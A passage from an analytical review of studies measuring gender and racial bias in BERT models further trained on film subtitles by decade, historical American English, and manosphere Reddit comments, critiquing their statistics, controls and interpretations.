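|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 1920s | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 1930s | −0.05 | 0.00 | −1.10 | −0.21 | −0.73 | 0.08 | −0.34 |
| 1940s | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.07 | −0.22 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
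| 1950s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| 1960s | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1970s | −0.48 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.09 | −0.08 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| 1980s | 0.07 | −0.18 | −0.70 | 0.12 | 0.36 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| 1990s | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.72 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2000s | 0.10 | 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.60 | −0.23 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| 2010s | 0.53 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 | −0.23 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

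The models for the 1910s and 1920s each had significant associations (p < 0.05) in five of the six tests. Later models had fewer and generally weaker ones, though the link between female names and family was still strong in the 2000s. Bertsch and colleagues interpret this as a decline in gender stereotypes that matches the history of society and film.

The effect sizes drop suddenly at 1930 and do not decline after that. From the 1930s to the 2010s, the average effect size is 0.02, and its correlation with the decade is 0.05. For career with general terms, the models for the 1910s and the 2010s both score 0.53. Other changes in film were more gradual. *Beyond the spotlight*, a study of film reviews, cites an analysis of a century of films that found a steady increase in female roles.

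The largest effect in the table, −1.10, links women with mathematics in the films of the 1930s, the opposite of the stereotype. May and colleagues' significance test is one-sided and can detect only associations in the expected direction. If Bertsch and colleagues used it unchanged, this result could not have been significant, however large it was. A count of significant results would then miss some of the clearest signs that the scores are unstable.

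The version with names and the version with general terms should also give similar results, since they test the same stereotype. Across the eleven models, the correlation between their results is 0.21 for career, 0.26 for mathematics and 0.42 for science.

At p < 0.05, about three of the 66 tests would be significant by chance alone, and Bertsch and colleagues do not mention a correction for this. Ten of the twelve tests in the first two decades are significant, which is far too many to attribute to chance if the tests are independent. But the six tests for each decade all use the same model, which was trained only once, so one unusual training run could affect all six. The evidence for a change at 1930 is therefore closer to a comparison of two models with nine others than to 66 separate findings.

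A test unrelated to gender gives some support to the idea that the models absorbed something of their period. It measures how much more strongly a model associates musical instruments with pleasantness than it does weapons. The difference peaked after the First World War, was lowest during and just after the Second, and rose again in the Vietnam era. Bertsch and colleagues connect this with patriotic and anti-war films. The match is suggestive, but it again depends on one model per decade, and the historical explanation seems to have been chosen after the results were known.

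### The score of the original BERT

Judging whether film text added stereotypes to BERT requires knowing which ones it already had. Bertsch and colleagues write that the original BERT has no significant associations on the six gender tests, citing May and colleagues. But May and colleagues' main results are for a large version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, whereas FilmBERT started from a smaller version that does not. Even the large version strongly associated men with mathematics.

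Meade and colleagues ran the same six tests on the smaller version and found four significant associations at p < 0.01.

| Test | BERT, as scored by Meade and colleagues | 1910s model | 1920s model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career, terms | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Career, names | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Maths, terms | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Maths, names | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Science, terms | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
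| Science, names | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

By these figures, the 1920s model is about as stereotyped as BERT, and the other ten are less stereotyped. If so, training on film dialogue weakened BERT's gender associations on average in every decade but the 1920s, which is nearly the opposite of the study's conclusion.

SEAT scores for the same model vary between studies, so that reading is not safe either. On the test of names and career, *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) reports a score of 0.48 for BERT, about half of Meade and colleagues' value. The choice of sentence vector may account for part of the difference. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also found significant bias in the original BERT on most of the tests, but noted that the results become erratic when the templates contain more context. Bertsch and colleagues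 would have needed to score the original BERT with the same code as the decade models to settle the question. They also report no SEAT scores for the FilmBERT trained on the whole collection, so they provide no direct test of the claim that film data as a whole increases gender bias.

Further training can change SEAT scores even without a new kind of text. When Meade and colleagues trained BERT further on Wikipedia, with more of the network randomly switched off, all six effect sizes rose by 0.08 to 0.26. *What Changed?* (2022) found that the score for names and career fell after fine-tuning on the Jigsaw dataset and rose after fine-tuning on RtGender. Differences of a few tenths between models trained on different decades are therefore hard to interpret without a control.

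### Sound, censorship and the amount of text

One of two explanations Bertsch and colleagues offer for the drop at 1930 is the arrival of sound. Silent films used as few written titles as possible, while the first sound films emphasized talk. They add that some film historians warn against treating the arrival of sound as a single dramatic turning point.

If the arrival of sound explains the drop, changing attitudes may have little to do with it. The title cards of silent films often narrate the story, whereas later subtitles are mostly speech. Narration is probably closer to the books and encyclopedia articles BERT was first trained on, and training on it may change the model's existing associations less. Comparing silent and sound films from the same few years around 1930 would help separate the effect of the text's form from the effect of its date.

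The other explanation is the Hays Code, a set of rules that Hollywood producers adopted in 1930. It required films to uphold social expectations and avoid social commentary. The Production Code Administration enforced it from 1934 to the mid-1950s and could impose large fines. Bertsch and colleagues argue that the Code removed questions about women's roles outside the home from mainstream films, so dialogue contained fewer explicit statements about gender for a model to learn.

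The timing only partly fits. The average effect size rises to 0.32 in the 1960s, after enforcement ended, but falls back to zero in the 1970s. The lowest average is in the 1930s, although the rules were not enforced for the first four years of that decade. The code could also have had the opposite effect, since films that always show women at home may strengthen the link between women and family. For the later decades, Bertsch and colleagues add that some biased lines come from satire, discussions of discrimination or films set in the past. A masked language model learns from these lines too, whatever the writer meant.

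The amount of text in each decade may be the most important difference between the models, but Bertsch and colleagues do not discuss it. They left out films from before 1910 because the collection has so few, so it probably has few from the 1910s as well. Because training is limited to 25 passes over the text, a decade with less text also gets fewer training steps. A model trained for a short time stays close to BERT, which has strong gender associations if Meade and colleagues' scores apply. The high scores for the 1910s and 1920s could then come from BERT's own stereotypes, which longer training on later decades reduced.

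The individual tests support this explanation only for the 1910s. The 1910s model's scores have a correlation of 0.69 with BERT's across the six tests, and both models score lowest for mathematics with general terms. For the 1920s model, the correlation is −0.55. Six values are too few to conclude much from, and the explanation fails if BERT's scores are near zero with the code that Bertsch and colleagues used.

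A model trained until its error on the training text stops falling can keep reducing that error on a small corpus by memorising it, so the decade models may also differ in how far they memorised their subtitles. Equal samples from each decade, equal numbers of training steps and several random seeds would remove most of these doubts. Researchers who train decade models on a balanced collection of American English have partly done this.

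### How missing words can look like missing bias

In some SEAT results on race, the models for the 1910s to the 1950s had fewer harmful associations with African Americans than later ones. Bertsch and colleagues warn strongly against concluding that older films were less prejudiced. They argue that films before the 1960s often used slurs for Black characters, while SEAT uses terms such as "African American" and typical African American names, so the models had no chance to learn prejudice about words that the films did not contain.

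Training changes a model's associations with a word mainly through sentences that contain it. If the word is absent from the training text, its score afterward reflects what BERT learned earlier and any side effects of other changes to the network. A low score can therefore mean that the text describes two groups similarly, or that it hardly mentions one of them.

The same can happen with gender. Suppose the films of one decade contain 1,000 lines about people's jobs, 700 about men and 300 about women, and the films of another decade contain ten, all about men. The second decade is more one-sided, but ten lines will barely change BERT. The model trained on that decade's subtitles may show no added association between men and careers, while the model for the more balanced decade does.

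The names used in SEAT may have produced a false trend of this kind. Bertsch and colleagues found slightly more evidence after 1950 of the "double bind", the tendency to see competent professional women as less likeable, and suggest that this reflects the growing number of women at work. But the names in that test include Kevin, Jeff, Lisa and Donna, which were probably much rarer in earlier films, so the test may have been unable to detect the stereotype in models trained on pre-1950 subtitles.

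Rarity is a weaker explanation for the tests that use words such as "she" and "woman", since these are common in any dialogue. But those tests also use words for mathematics and science, which are presumably rare in most films.

### Old and new films from Bollywood and Hollywood

Comparing decades within one collection cannot show whether a change is specific to that film industry or common to the period. In *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021) trained BERT on four sets of English subtitles, one for each industry and period, from Bollywood (Hindi-language films from Mumbai) and Hollywood films of 1950–69 and 2000–20. They chose the 100 highest-earning films per decade from each industry. Unlike Bertsch and colleagues' decade models, these models all had the same amount of training, 10,000 steps.

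They gave each model two prompts, "A woman should be a ____ by occupation" and the same sentence with "man". They took the ten most likely words for each prompt and averaged published ratings of how pleasant people find those words, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the first five words and the average for all ten.

| Model | Woman should be a … | Rating | Man should be a … | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
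| Original BERT | man, widow, woman, doctor, slave | 4.80 | man, soldier, gentleman, farmer, merchant | 5.48 |
| Old Bollywood | prostitute, servant, woman, slave, bachelor | 4.64 | man, gentleman, lawyer, servant, doctor | 5.00 |
| New Bollywood | doctor, woman, servant, lawyer, maid | 5.70 | doctor, lawyer, policeman, man, farmer | 5.30 |
| Old Hollywood | woman, slave, servant, nurse, lady | 5.30 | carpenter, policeman, lawyer, soldier, farmer | 5.00 |
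| New Hollywood | woman, lawyer, doctor, nurse, teacher | 5.70 | man, lawyer, soldier, doctor, carpenter | 5.78 |

The published table lists "lawyer" twice for men in old Bollywood films. This must be an error, because each word in BERT's vocabulary can appear only once in a ranking. The columns for new films were also originally labelled as old, which Khadilkar and colleagues corrected in 2022.

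With four models, the effects of period and industry can be estimated separately. Let *B* and *H* be the ratings for Bollywood and Hollywood. Then

$$\text{period}=\tfrac12\big[(B_{new}-B_{old})+(H_{new}-H_{old})\big]$$

$$\text{industry}=\tfrac12\big[(B_{old}-H_{old})+(B_{new}-H_{new})\big]$$

For the prompt about women, the period effect is 0.73 and the industry effect is −0.33. The ratings rose over time in both Bollywood and Hollywood, so the change cannot be specific to either industry. Data from Bollywood alone would have shown a rise of 1.06, but not how much of that rise also occurred in Hollywood.

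However, the ratings for men also rose, with a period effect of 0.54. The rise for women was 0.76 larger than the rise for men in Bollywood and 0.38 smaller in Hollywood. The two industries therefore share no clear change specific to gender. Khadilkar and colleagues link the faster rise for women in Bollywood to campaigns for women's rights in India, but one prompt and one trained model per corpus are not enough to support that explanation.

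Pleasantness is also a poor measure of stereotypes, because "nurse" and "teacher" are pleasant words that fit an old stereotype of women's work. A better measure is how many of the ten predictions for women also appear in the list for men. The original BERT's two lists share eight words. Each old-film model's lists share five, and each new-film model's lists share four. After BERT is trained on films, words such as "maid" and "nurse" appear only for women, and words such as "policeman" and "carpenter" only for men.

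This is some evidence that training on film dialogue made BERT distinguish more sharply between men's and women's jobs, and there is no sign that newer films had a weaker effect. Since it happened with all four corpora, neither the country nor the period explains it. But all four corpora consist of subtitles, so the cause could also be everyday English in general. The original BERT fills in "woman" as a man's occupation, so part of the change may be BERT getting better at completing the prompt. A model trained equally long on other conversational text would help separate these explanations.

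The prompt "A beautiful woman should have ____ skin" gave a similar result. BERT's top prediction was "soft", while all four film models' top prediction was "fair". This suggests that both industries share a preference for fair skin, but without the same prompt about men, it is unclear whether the preference is specific to women.

An earlier version of the study, *An Unfair Affinity Toward Fairness* (Khadilkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2021), used only 40 films per decade. Its predictions are nearly the same, and for women in old Bollywood films all ten words are in the same order. The match is surprisingly close given the different amounts of training text, but it is weaker evidence than a repetition with new films would be, because the 40 highest-earning films of a decade are presumably also among the top 100.

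Translation complicates the comparison between industries. The English subtitles of a Hindi film were written by a translator, perhaps decades after the film came out, so "Old Bollywood" may combine the attitudes of the 1950s and 1960s with more recent English. Censorship may also affect the comparison. "Prostitute" is absent from the Hollywood predictions for women in 1950–69 but present in those for 2000–20. This difference may reflect what filmmakers were free to mention more than how they saw women.

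Khadilkar and colleagues also trained static word vectors on the films alone, which avoids any stereotypes already in BERT. They measured how much closer jobs such as "captain" and "architect" lay to male words than jobs such as "nurse" and "librarian" did. In the preprint, the scores are 0.601 for old and 0.543 for new Bollywood films, and 0.456 and 0.410 for Hollywood. The scores fell by about 0.05 over time in both industries, which is less than the gap of about 0.14 between the industries.

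To check that the method did not create the bias, the researchers randomly swapped male and female pronouns in the subtitles and trained new vectors. The score fell to 0.016, with a margin of 0.039, which shows that it depends on how the films use pronouns. But male pronouns are more common in these films, and random swapping also makes "he" and "she" about equally common. The check therefore does not separate the effect of the jobs that men and women have in the dialogue from the effect of how often the dialogue mentions men. Valentini and colleagues showed that such a difference in frequency can distort these vectors by itself.

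## American English by decade: corpus size against era

The film decades that Bertsch and colleagues compared probably differ in amount of text as well as in attitudes, and the two effects are hard to separate. They are easier to separate with the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), which contains about 475 million words from the 1820s to the 2010s, in a balanced mix of fiction, non-fiction, newspapers and magazines. Qiu and Xu (2022) report in *HistBERT* that it has more than 20 million words for every decade from the 1910s to the 2000s, so researchers can draw samples of equal size from each of those decades.

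Models of twentieth-century English can also be compared with outside records. The US census counts the men and women in each occupation, and psychologists have asked people which character traits they associate with each gender. If a model's associations match the census, it may have learned only the true proportions. A match with the trait surveys is better evidence of a stereotype, because those surveys record beliefs.

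Garg and colleagues trained static word vectors separately on each decade of COHA and Google Books, then compared them with women's share of occupations and with a survey about traits. In every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, occupations with a larger share of women leaned more towards women in the vectors, and a given lean corresponded to about the same share in each decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average lean of occupations moved towards women as women's share of those jobs grew. The trait survey was run in 1977 and repeated in 1990, and the vectors for the 1970s and the 1990s each agreed with their own decade's survey (p < 0.0002). These results do not show whether the 1970s vectors fit the 1977 survey any better than the 1990 one.

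### Training on the 1990s

Ge, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, applied these measures to continued pretraining. They further trained four general-purpose models of similar size (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) on COHA's text from 1990 to 1999, which has 30.6 million words in 2.4 million sentences. BERT and RoBERTa are masked language models, while GPT-2 predicts each word from those before it and XLNet learns to predict words in many different orders.

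The 1990 trait survey gives each adjective a score from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral and higher values are more male. "Forceful" scores 93, "logical" 79, "gentle" 21 and "sentimental" 11. For occupations, the researchers subtracted the share of men from the share of women in the 1990 census. Nurses were 92% women, which gives a score of 0.84, and carpenters were 2% women, which gives −0.96.

BERT passes text through twelve layers, each of which computes a new vector for every word piece. Ge and colleagues gave each model one word at a time, without a sentence, and took the word's vector from every layer. They then calculated the word's relative distance to male and female terms, as Garg and colleagues had done.

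To measure agreement, they fitted a straight line that relates each word's lean in the model to its survey score or census figure. If *yᵢ* is the real score of word *i*, *ŷᵢ* the score that the line predicts and *ȳ* the average score, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

R² is the square of the correlation between the model's lean and the score. It is 0 if the lean does not help predict the score and 1 if the lean predicts it perfectly.

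The baseline was a set of static Word2Vec vectors trained from scratch on the same 1990s text. Its R² was 0.099 for adjectives and 0.284 for occupations. The paper shows BERT's values only in charts, but its text gives bounds on them.

| R² | Adjectives, against the survey | Occupations, against the census |
|---|---|---|
| Words tested | About 270 | About 105 |
| Word2Vec | 0.099 | 0.284 |
| BERT before further training | Below 0.099 in every layer | Already above 0.284 |
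| BERT after further training | Above 0.099 in layers 1 to 5 | Above 0.284 in layers 1 to 5 |

The improvement is clearest for adjectives, where BERT went from below the baseline to above it. On occupations, BERT was already above the baseline before training on the 1990s text, but Ge and colleagues found that training raised its agreement there too. The gains were largest in the lower and middle layers, and the researchers recommend averaging a word's vectors up to the sixth layer.

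RoBERTa and XLNet improved less evenly, and GPT-2 improved least. RoBERTa did not outperform Word2Vec on either measure, so the result for BERT does not hold for masked models in general. Part of the gap may come from the test. RoBERTa and GPT-2 treat the space before a word as part of the token, so a word presented alone, without that space, may become a token that was rare in training.

Ge and colleagues also repeated the training with ten seeds. The standard deviation of R² was about 0.01 for the average up to the sixth layer, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the main result. The film studies trained only one model per decade, so we can't draw the same conclusion about their results.

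The choice of words is a larger source of uncertainty, and more seeds do not reduce it. With about 270 adjectives, an R² of 0.099 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.17. With about 105 occupations, an R² of 0.284 has an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.43. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the models are tested on the same words, but a narrow lead over Word2Vec could still disappear with a different word list.

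Some of the words are also poor tests. The supposedly neutral adjectives include "masculine", "feminine" and "effeminate", which a model can place correctly without any stereotype. "Masculine" and "feminine" have the most extreme scores in the survey, 96 and 8, so they strongly influence the fitted line. In the census data, "doctor", "surgeon" and "physician" have the same figure, and about one-third of mechanics are women, which is hard to believe for 1990.

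### The missing control corpus

The rise in R² does not show that BERT learned the attitudes of the 1990s, because Ge and colleagues did not train a model on an equal amount of text from another period. Text from the 1950s might have raised agreement with the 1990 survey just as much.

The form of the text could also matter. The researchers removed all punctuation, and the sentences average only 13 words. Training on short, unpunctuated sentences may make BERT better at representing a word presented alone, whatever the text contains about men and women.

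The comparison with Word2Vec cannot settle this, because Word2Vec was trained only on the 1990s text, while BERT had already been trained on about a hundred times as much. The baseline is also rather low compared with Garg and colleagues' Google News vectors, which were trained on about 100 billion words and had an R² of 0.46 with census shares for a similar list of occupations.

COHA would allow a much better test. A researcher could train BERT on 20 million words from the 1970s and, separately, on 20 million from the 1990s, then compare both models with both trait surveys. Let *R²(a, b)* be the agreement between the model for decade *a* and the survey of year *b*. The effect of matching the period is then

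$$\big[R^2(1990s,1990)-R^2(1970s,1990)\big]-\big[R^2(1990s,1977)-R^2(1970s,1977)\big]$$

If the 1990s text is better training material overall, its advantage appears in both brackets and cancels. A positive result means that each decade's text tends to suit the survey from its own decade. With ten seeds per decade and a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, random variation in training would give the result a standard error of about 0.006, so even a small effect would be detectable for a given list of words.

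### Agreement with a survey and strength of stereotype

Even with that control, a higher R² would not mean that a model had become more stereotyped, because R² measures how strongly the model's leans correlate with the survey scores and stays the same if all the leans double or halve. The example below uses real survey scores, in brackets, and invented leans, where positive means male.

| Invented example | "forceful" (93) | "logical" (79) | "patient" (32) | "gentle" (21) | R² | Gap between male and female traits |
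|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | −2 | 2 | −10 | 0.51 | 8 |
| After training, outcome A | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0.94 | 4 |
| After training, outcome B | 9 | 3 | −3 | −9 | 0.94 | 12 |

The last column is the average lean of the two male traits minus that of the two female ones. In outcome A, the model agrees much better with the survey, but its stereotypes are half as strong as before. In outcome B, they are 50% stronger than before. R² is the same for both and would stay the same if every lean changed sign, so a study also needs to report the slope of the line. Ge and colleagues report only R² values, so their results can't show whether the 1990s text strengthened BERT's stereotypes or only put its associations in an order closer to the survey's.

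The stereotype score comes closer to measuring strength. *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (Zhou, Bollegala and Camacho-Collados, 2024) applied it to COHABERT, a set of RoBERTa models trained further on COHA text from successive decades between 1810 and 2000. Their gender scores averaged 45.7 on CrowS-Pairs and 47.9 on StereoSet; 50 is neutral on both. Scored the same way, RoBERTa models trained on Twitter posts from 2020 to 2022 averaged 48.6 and 58.0.

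The COHABERT models' slight preference against gender stereotypes is more likely to come from guessing than from a real tendency in American writing since 1810. Their overall StereoSet score, across all types of bias, was 49.9, almost exactly what guessing would produce, and the study gives no language modelling scores. StereoSet's sentences, which crowd workers wrote around 2020, must also differ greatly from the training text of a model for the 1830s.

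The gender scores on StereoSet had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across the decades. Models guessing at random on the 255 public gender items would have had a standard deviation of about 3.1. The scores therefore show little sign of a difference between decades, although the text itself changed over this period. *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2019) found that these associations declined between 1800 and 2000 in millions of digitised books.

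*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) fine-tuned several generative models on books from different decades and found a clearer change in level. The version of Llama 3 trained on books from the 1950s depicted chief executives as men in 60% of cases and as women in 8%. With books from the 2010s, the figures were 42% and 22%. This looks like transfer, but more women ran companies by the 2010s, so the model may have learned that change as much as a change in stereotypes.

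### Single decades and growing corpora

Three of the four researchers behind the 2024 study, Yingqiu Ge, Jinghang Gu and Chu-Ren Huang, have since studied corpus size against era with Huiheng Zeng. Their conference abstract, *When More Data Is Not Enough*, is listed under 10 May 2026 in George Washington University's *The 38th North American Conference on Chinese Linguistics (NACCL-38) Program* (2026). It contains no figures, and no full paper seems to have followed by early December 2026, so its findings are provisional.

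The researchers trained BERT further on English text from each decade between the 1910s and the 2010s. They also trained models on growing corpora, beginning with the 1950s and adding later decades up to the 2010s. They then compared the models with gender surveys and with the numbers of men and women in each occupation.

There was no linear relationship between the amount of text and the gain in agreement, and agreement with a 1950s survey did not rise steadily as the corpus grew. Agreement was also not always highest when the text and the survey came from the same period. The researchers concluded that BERT had picked up long-lasting ideas about gender rather than the attitudes of one decade.

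These results count against the simplest size explanation, that more text of any kind brings the model closer to human attitudes. Size may still have an effect, because each addition to the corpus also moved its average date further from the 1950s. More text could have improved the model's agreement with the 1950s survey while the later dates reduced it, cancelling the gain. A cleaner test would use samples of 5, 10 and 20 million words from the same decade.

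An earlier result also suggests that more training brings limited gains, though it concerns word meaning, not gender. Qiu and Xu trained one BERT model for 200,000 steps on ten decades of COHA and another for 10,000 steps on documents containing the word "coach". They scored how similar two uses of a word were with each model and compared the scores with people's judgments. Each model's scores agreed significantly with those judgments for 12 of 16 words, compared with 10 for the original BERT.

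The models trained on growing corpora gave results much like those trained on single decades, but with a time lag. The researchers connect this lag with language responding late to historical events. Part of it may be arithmetic, because a running average changes more slowly than its latest value. For example, if every decade supplied the same amount of text and the association of "secretary" with women dropped suddenly in the 1970s, the average association across the growing corpus would fall more gradually.

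| Invented association with women | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of that decade alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All text since the 1950s | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The language in the example changes at once, but the average association in the growing corpus takes until the 1980s to get halfway to the new value. A model that learned this average would show the same delay. The lag is therefore some evidence that the models respond to the text, but only weak evidence that the language was slow to change.

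The occupation results have a similar problem. The curves of agreement with data from the 1950s, 1970s and 1990s had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The researchers take this as a sign that language preserves a stable picture of men's and women's work.

The curves would look alike even if the models had learned nothing specific to any period, provided that the occupation data changed little in their ordering. Nursing was mostly women's work and carpentry mostly men's work throughout. Suppose the gender shares in the 1950s and the 1990s have a correlation of *ρ*, and whatever changed between them is unrelated to the model's leans. Then

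$$R^2_{1990s}=\rho^2\,R^2_{1950s}$$

If *ρ* is 0.9, a model with an R² of 0.30 against the 1950s data has an R² of about 0.24 against the 1990s data, and a model with 0.20 has about 0.16. Every value shrinks by the same factor, so the curve gets lower but keeps its shape.

R² also can't detect a change that affects all occupations equally. If the share of women rose by ten percentage points in every job, R² would stay the same. Garg and colleagues found a shift from the 1950s to the 1990s in the average lean of occupations, which R² does not measure. The BERT models could therefore have followed that shift closely without their curves showing it. Reporting the average lean beside R² would reveal any such shift.

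Neither corpus size nor the attitudes of a matching decade fully explains the results. The survey results could mean that the model learns which traits and jobs most twentieth-century writing associates with women, but relatively little about when the text was written. They could also mean that any further training on short English sentences makes the model's existing associations easier to measure. A control corpus of recent general English, cut to the same size and prepared in the same way, would help to separate these explanations.

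### Matching a survey and following change

Larger language models also tend to match attitudes at one time better than they track changes. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared six models' predictions with surveys from the same countries in different years. The models often matched a country's attitudes in one year, but their predictions for different years were too similar. Where attitudes had shifted strongly, the models predicted the direction of the shift better than its size. The study covers many topics besides gender, and its models were not trained on single decades, but it shows why one good match with a 1990 survey is weak evidence that a model represents 1990 in particular.

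A mismatch between a model and a survey is also ambiguous, because published writing is not a sample of what people think. Garg and colleagues warn that text from 1910 may not fully reflect popular attitudes of the time. *Chronologic* (2026) raises the same doubt about models trained on historical text, which may capture the texts but not the minds of the people who wrote them. A BERT trained on 1950s novels and newspapers could learn their stereotypes accurately and still fail to match a 1950s survey, so a survey cannot replace a measurement of the text.

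Another problem is that BERT was trained on modern books and Wikipedia before any historical text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) avoided this by putting questions from old opinion surveys to talkie-1930-13b, a generative model pretrained only on text published before 1930. That model needed 260 billion tokens, however, while COHA has only 20 to 30 million words for most decades of the twentieth century, about one ten-thousandth as much. Researchers who want a separate BERT for each decade of COHA will therefore probably have to keep starting from a modern one.

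## Corpora matched in subject and size: forum posts and news

Text from different decades differs in subject, style and amount as well as in how it treats men and women. Posts from the same forums and years differ much less. A researcher can sort these posts by how sexist they are to get a domain corpus and a control corpus from a single source.

Gross, Krenn and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Effects of Inducing Gender Bias in Language Models*, did this with comments from the manosphere, a loose network of websites and forums about men and masculinity whose members often hold that women dominate men. They downloaded about 13 million comments posted after 1 January 2019 on eleven Reddit forums, and had about 9 million left after removing duplicates. The forums cover men's rights activists, pickup artists, incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate) and Men Going Their Own Way,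 a movement that rejects relationships with women.

The researchers then fine-tuned a BERT classifier to recognise sexism and used it to rank the comments by their probability of being sexist. The classifier labelled 1,886,288 of them, about a fifth, as sexist. The researchers trained a model called MoreSexistBERT on these comments and another, LessSexistBERT, on the same number from the bottom of the ranking. They left out the more than 5 million comments in between. Both models started from BERT and had the same training settings.

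The pair addresses a doubt about an earlier model, HateBERT. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) made it by training BERT further on 1.48 million messages from communities that Reddit had banned for abusive content. HateBERT detected abusive language better than BERT did. Gross and colleagues point out that the improvement could come from the hatred in the messages or from the change of domain, since Reddit posts read very differently from books and Wikipedia. In the newer pair, LessSexistBERT is the control. Both models went through the same change of domain, from books to forum posts, so a difference between them should come from sexism in the text, provided that the classifier sorted the comments by sexism and nothing else.

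### Counting the negative words for each gender

The main test used 8,604 short templates such as "the girl is a ____" and "all men are ____". For each template, the researchers kept a model's most likely words until their probabilities added up to 30%. Two annotators then picked out the negative words and sorted them into nine categories. The researchers counted only words that a model gave to men alone or women alone, and they counted different forms of a word, such as "creep" and "creepy", once.

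The table gives the number of negative words that each model produced only for men, followed by the number only for women.

| Category | BERT | HateBERT | LessSexistBERT | MoreSexistBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (slurs, "evil", "burden") | 12:10 | 7:15 | 10:13 | 6:29 |
| Objectification | 5:3 | 0:5 | 1:7 | 2:9 |
| Weakness | 4:8 | 4:1 | 6:2 | 9:5 |
| Violence and power | 7:1 | 1:2 | 2:0 | 2:1 |
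| Animals | 9:4 | 1:4 | 1:1 | 3:1 |
| Stupidity | 5:2 | 2:1 | 3:0 | 2:0 |
| Denial of worth or existence | 15:2 | 0:0 | 0:2 | 1:3 |
| Weirdness and disgust | 5:1 | 2:4 | 1:1 | 2:2 |
| Feeling bad | 3:3 | 1:0 | 2:3 | 3:1 |
| All nine | 65:34 | 18:32 | 26:29 | 30:51 |
| Share given only to women | 34% | 64% | 53% | 63% |

Gross and colleagues conclude that the training text caused both a domain shift and a shift in gender bias. The totals fit that conclusion. Women receive a third of BERT's one-sided negative words, about half of LessSexistBERT's and almost two thirds of MoreSexistBERT's. But the two forum models share much more of the change in some categories than in others.

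### Changes that both forum models share

Objectification changed mainly with the domain. BERT produced two more objectifying words for men than for women. LessSexistBERT, trained on the least sexist comments, produced six more for women, and MoreSexistBERT produced seven more, so nearly the whole change appears in LessSexistBERT. The words for men presented them as "tools" or "utilities", while those for women presented them as things to buy or use for sex. Both forum models also produced "plate", manosphere slang for one of several women whom a man is dating at once.

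Weakness words changed in the opposite direction. BERT gave more of them, such as "attacked" and "kidnapped", to women, but both forum models gave more to men. Gross and colleagues connect this with the manosphere's picture of men as victims of women, and with insults between its factions, since pickup artists often call the men who avoid women losers. But HateBERT, trained on text from other communities between 2012 and 2015, shows the same reversal, 4:1, so the cause may be how people insult each other on Reddit rather than anything particular to men's forums.

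Manosphere slang is the clearest sign that the two corpora share a domain. LessSexistBERT and MoreSexistBERT each produced four negative slang words for men only and two for women only, while BERT and HateBERT produced none.

A change that both models share may still come from sexism in the comments. LessSexistBERT was trained on the fifth of the forum comments that a classifier rated least sexist, and that classifier had learned from other kinds of text. One of its two training collections consisted of about 10,000 tweets along with statements from psychological questionnaires, according to GESIS, a social science institute whose researchers helped build the collection. Such a classifier could easily miss the slang sense of "plate". To the extent that both sets of comments contain the same forum sexism, comparing the two models understates its effect.

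HateBERT is a rough third comparison, although Caselli and colleagues report that its corpus was biased towards one forum, r/fatpeoplehate. This bias may explain why HateBERT's words in the animal category were "ox", "elephant", "cow" and "pig" for women but only "dog" for men, since insults about weight would produce such words. If so, the result is a small piece of evidence for transfer, because the words match the particular hostility of the corpus and not just hostility in general.

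### Changes in the more sexist model alone

The two forum models differ mainly in toxicity. Of its one-sided toxic words, LessSexistBERT assigned 13 of 23 to women, and MoreSexistBERT assigned 29 of 35. The new words for women include "devils", "monster", "poison" and "plague". Without this category, the totals are 16:16 for LessSexistBERT and 24:22 for MoreSexistBERT, so the difference between them nearly disappears.

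Gross and colleagues write that MoreSexistBERT was more derogatory towards women in every category except stupidity, feeling bad and manosphere slang. The counts only partly support this. In the animal category, the count stayed at one for women but rose from one to three for men. Weakness rose by three for both genders, and denial of worth and disgust each rose by one for both. Negative feelings leaned slightly towards women in LessSexistBERT and towards men in MoreSexistBERT.

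If each word were an independent observation, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would give a p-value of about 0.04 for the difference in toxicity between the two models. The real evidence is weaker because words from one model are not independent and toxicity is the most striking of nine categories.

Some toxic words also carry gender in their meaning. People use "slut" almost only for women, both in these forums and elsewhere, so a model that applies it only to women has learned what the word means. If the model produces the word more readily than BERT does, it has also learned something about the forums' hostility, but not a stereotype in the sense of a neutral word that leans towards one gender. "Poison" and "parasite" are better evidence of a stereotype because their meanings don't specify a gender.

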